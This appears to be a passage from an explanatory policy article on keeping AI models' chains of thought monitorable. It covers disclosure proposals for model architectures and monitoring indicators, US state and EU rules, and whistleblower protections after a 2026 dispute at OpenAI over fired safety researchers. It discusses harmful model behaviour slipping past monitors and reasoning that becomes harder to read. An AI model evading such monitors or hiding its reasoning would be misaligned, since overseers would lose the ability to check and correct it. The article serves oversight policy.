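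- Every six months or so, companies would share their evidence on how well people can monitor different architectures. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and publish their own findings, with trade secrets removed.
- Each company would publish a policy that says which architectures could make monitoring harder, what evidence would show that one of them is acceptable, and how the company weighs performance against monitoring. It would also give a rough idea of how much computing power and how many researchers it devotes to such architectures.

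The plan would cover a shelved model only if the model was already strong. If the company had stopped after small experiments, outsiders might see only that its research spending rose and then fell.

The reports could also reveal more than the company intends. Suppose most of its models have about the same depth as the reference model, but one near-frontier prototype is 50 times as deep. If that range were published, rivals would learn that somebody had made a very deep architecture work. The company could instead give the prototype's figure only to the evaluators and let them confirm publicly that no model in regular use is more than, say, twice as deep as the reference. Outsiders would then have a verified limit rather than a vague refusal. Redwood accepts that its plan would require companies to share some intellectual property, but thinks the public interest justifies it.

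Davies and Bearman want companies to add a few standard facts to the system cards they already publish. Their proposal began as a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2026, and they updated it in November after OpenAI's disclosures about Astra. It has five indicators:

1. whether qualified outsiders can read the raw chain of thought and check relevant details of the architecture
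2. how readable the text is
3. how well it matches the model's actual reasoning
4. how much harmful behaviour gets past the company's monitors
5. how much better a monitor does when it can read the chain of thought as well as see the model's actions

Only the first indicator gives anyone direct access to sensitive material. Raw chains of thought sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out, and rivals could use them to train their own models. Davies and Bearman would therefore give access only to groups such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the company.

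They chose the indicators from 21 candidates, scored partly on whether outsiders could verify them and whether companies would realistically agree to report them. They mostly avoided measures of what makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, because reporting these would reveal commercially sensitive details of training. They specify what companies should report but not which test to use, which leaves room for better methods and makes it harder to train a model just to score well.

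Davies and Bearman compared the public disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three fully reported the fifth indicator but only partly reported the other four. The companies also defined and measured the indicators differently, so outsiders couldn't easily compare them. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating the comparison with evaluators who have deeper access.

Shared reporting could make restraint easier by giving a company some assurance that its competitors were also making sacrifices to keep their models readable. But OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor and released it anyway, so embarrassment may not be enough to stop a company. A shelved architecture has no system card, but Davies and Bearman suggest that companies might also disclose their internal policies on monitoring, which would be a natural place to state a refusal.

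### What the law requires

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the summer's incidents a "warning shot". Two of the best-known state laws are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice helps companies show that they comply with its AI Act. The table outlines the main provisions, though later amendments or official guidance may change the details.

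| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models used only inside the company | The largest developers must address the risks and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments | Broadly similar to California | Mainly covers models placed on the EU market, including the risks during their development |
| Trade secrets | The company may redact them from public documents but must describe and justify the redactions | Allows redactions | The EU's AI Office gets fuller reports than the public |
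| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents when they report certain dangers | No section of its own; general employment law applies | Signatories promise not to retaliate against workers who go to the authorities |

None of these rules clearly covers a capability that a company never built into a large model. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so it wouldn't cover a few small experiments with latent reasoning. A full-scale prototype would be different, even if the company never released it, because California's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and storing a frontier model as well as from using or selling it.

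A company could choose to bring its refusal under SB 53, the California law that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any material change to it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following it. If a company wrote "we will not use models whose reasoning we cannot monitor" into its framework and then secretly broke that promise, the state's attorney general could act. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for such a company, but it would also have to explain itself in public.

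A company can also go further than these rules by hiring an outside auditor. The auditor could in principle check that a shelved model has stayed shelved, but only if their agreement covers abandoned research. A company that wants people to believe it has given up a capability should ask for an agreement that does.

### Staff caught between confidentiality and warning

Outside oversight depends on employees, because they know what the official documents leave out. In a 2024 open letter, current and former staff of leading AI companies complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. They added, The Hill reported, that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. California's SB 53 partly fills that gap by also protecting reports of certain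 serious dangers. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but doesn't list independent evaluators such as METR.

In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI showed why that matters. The company had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper that urged developers to keep chains of thought monitorable. On 8 October the three posted a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership. The company replied the next morning that a thorough investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

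OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't say exactly what the researchers had done. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives their side. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI monitorable, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

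*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) added more details later that month. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research and helped write its plan on architectures. The researchers said they had never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

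Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a communication rule while trying to make AI safer. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, because a lasting record could have supported either side. A company has legitimate reasons to investigate possible leaks. But if it disciplines someone over how they talked to an evaluator and won't explain what they did wrong, other employees can't know which conversations could get them punished.

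Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October, asking what the three had shared and why that justified firing them. They also asked him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to keep the company's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. They wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. According to Constantin, the lawmakers cited The New York Times for this exchange. If the account is accurate, an internal channel for warnings was not enough.

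Staff who work on a shared promise between companies have to talk to competitors and evaluators. Their company should tell them in writing which layers of information they may discuss and with whom, and give them a channel that keeps a record both sides can rely on later. If the company suspects a breach, someone outside management should review the evidence before anyone is dismissed, and the company should be able to tell the evaluator involved which rule the person broke.

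Without such protection, evaluators learn much less from interviewing employees. Suppose ten employees know a company is secretly using a technique it claims to have given up, and each has an independent 20% chance of telling the evaluator. The evaluator then has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If fear of dismissal reduces each person's chance of telling to 2%, the evaluator's chance falls to 18%. In the earlier example, where undetected cheating was worth $4 billion, an 89% chance would be enough to deter the company even with the smaller penalty, but an 18% chance would be too low even with the larger one.
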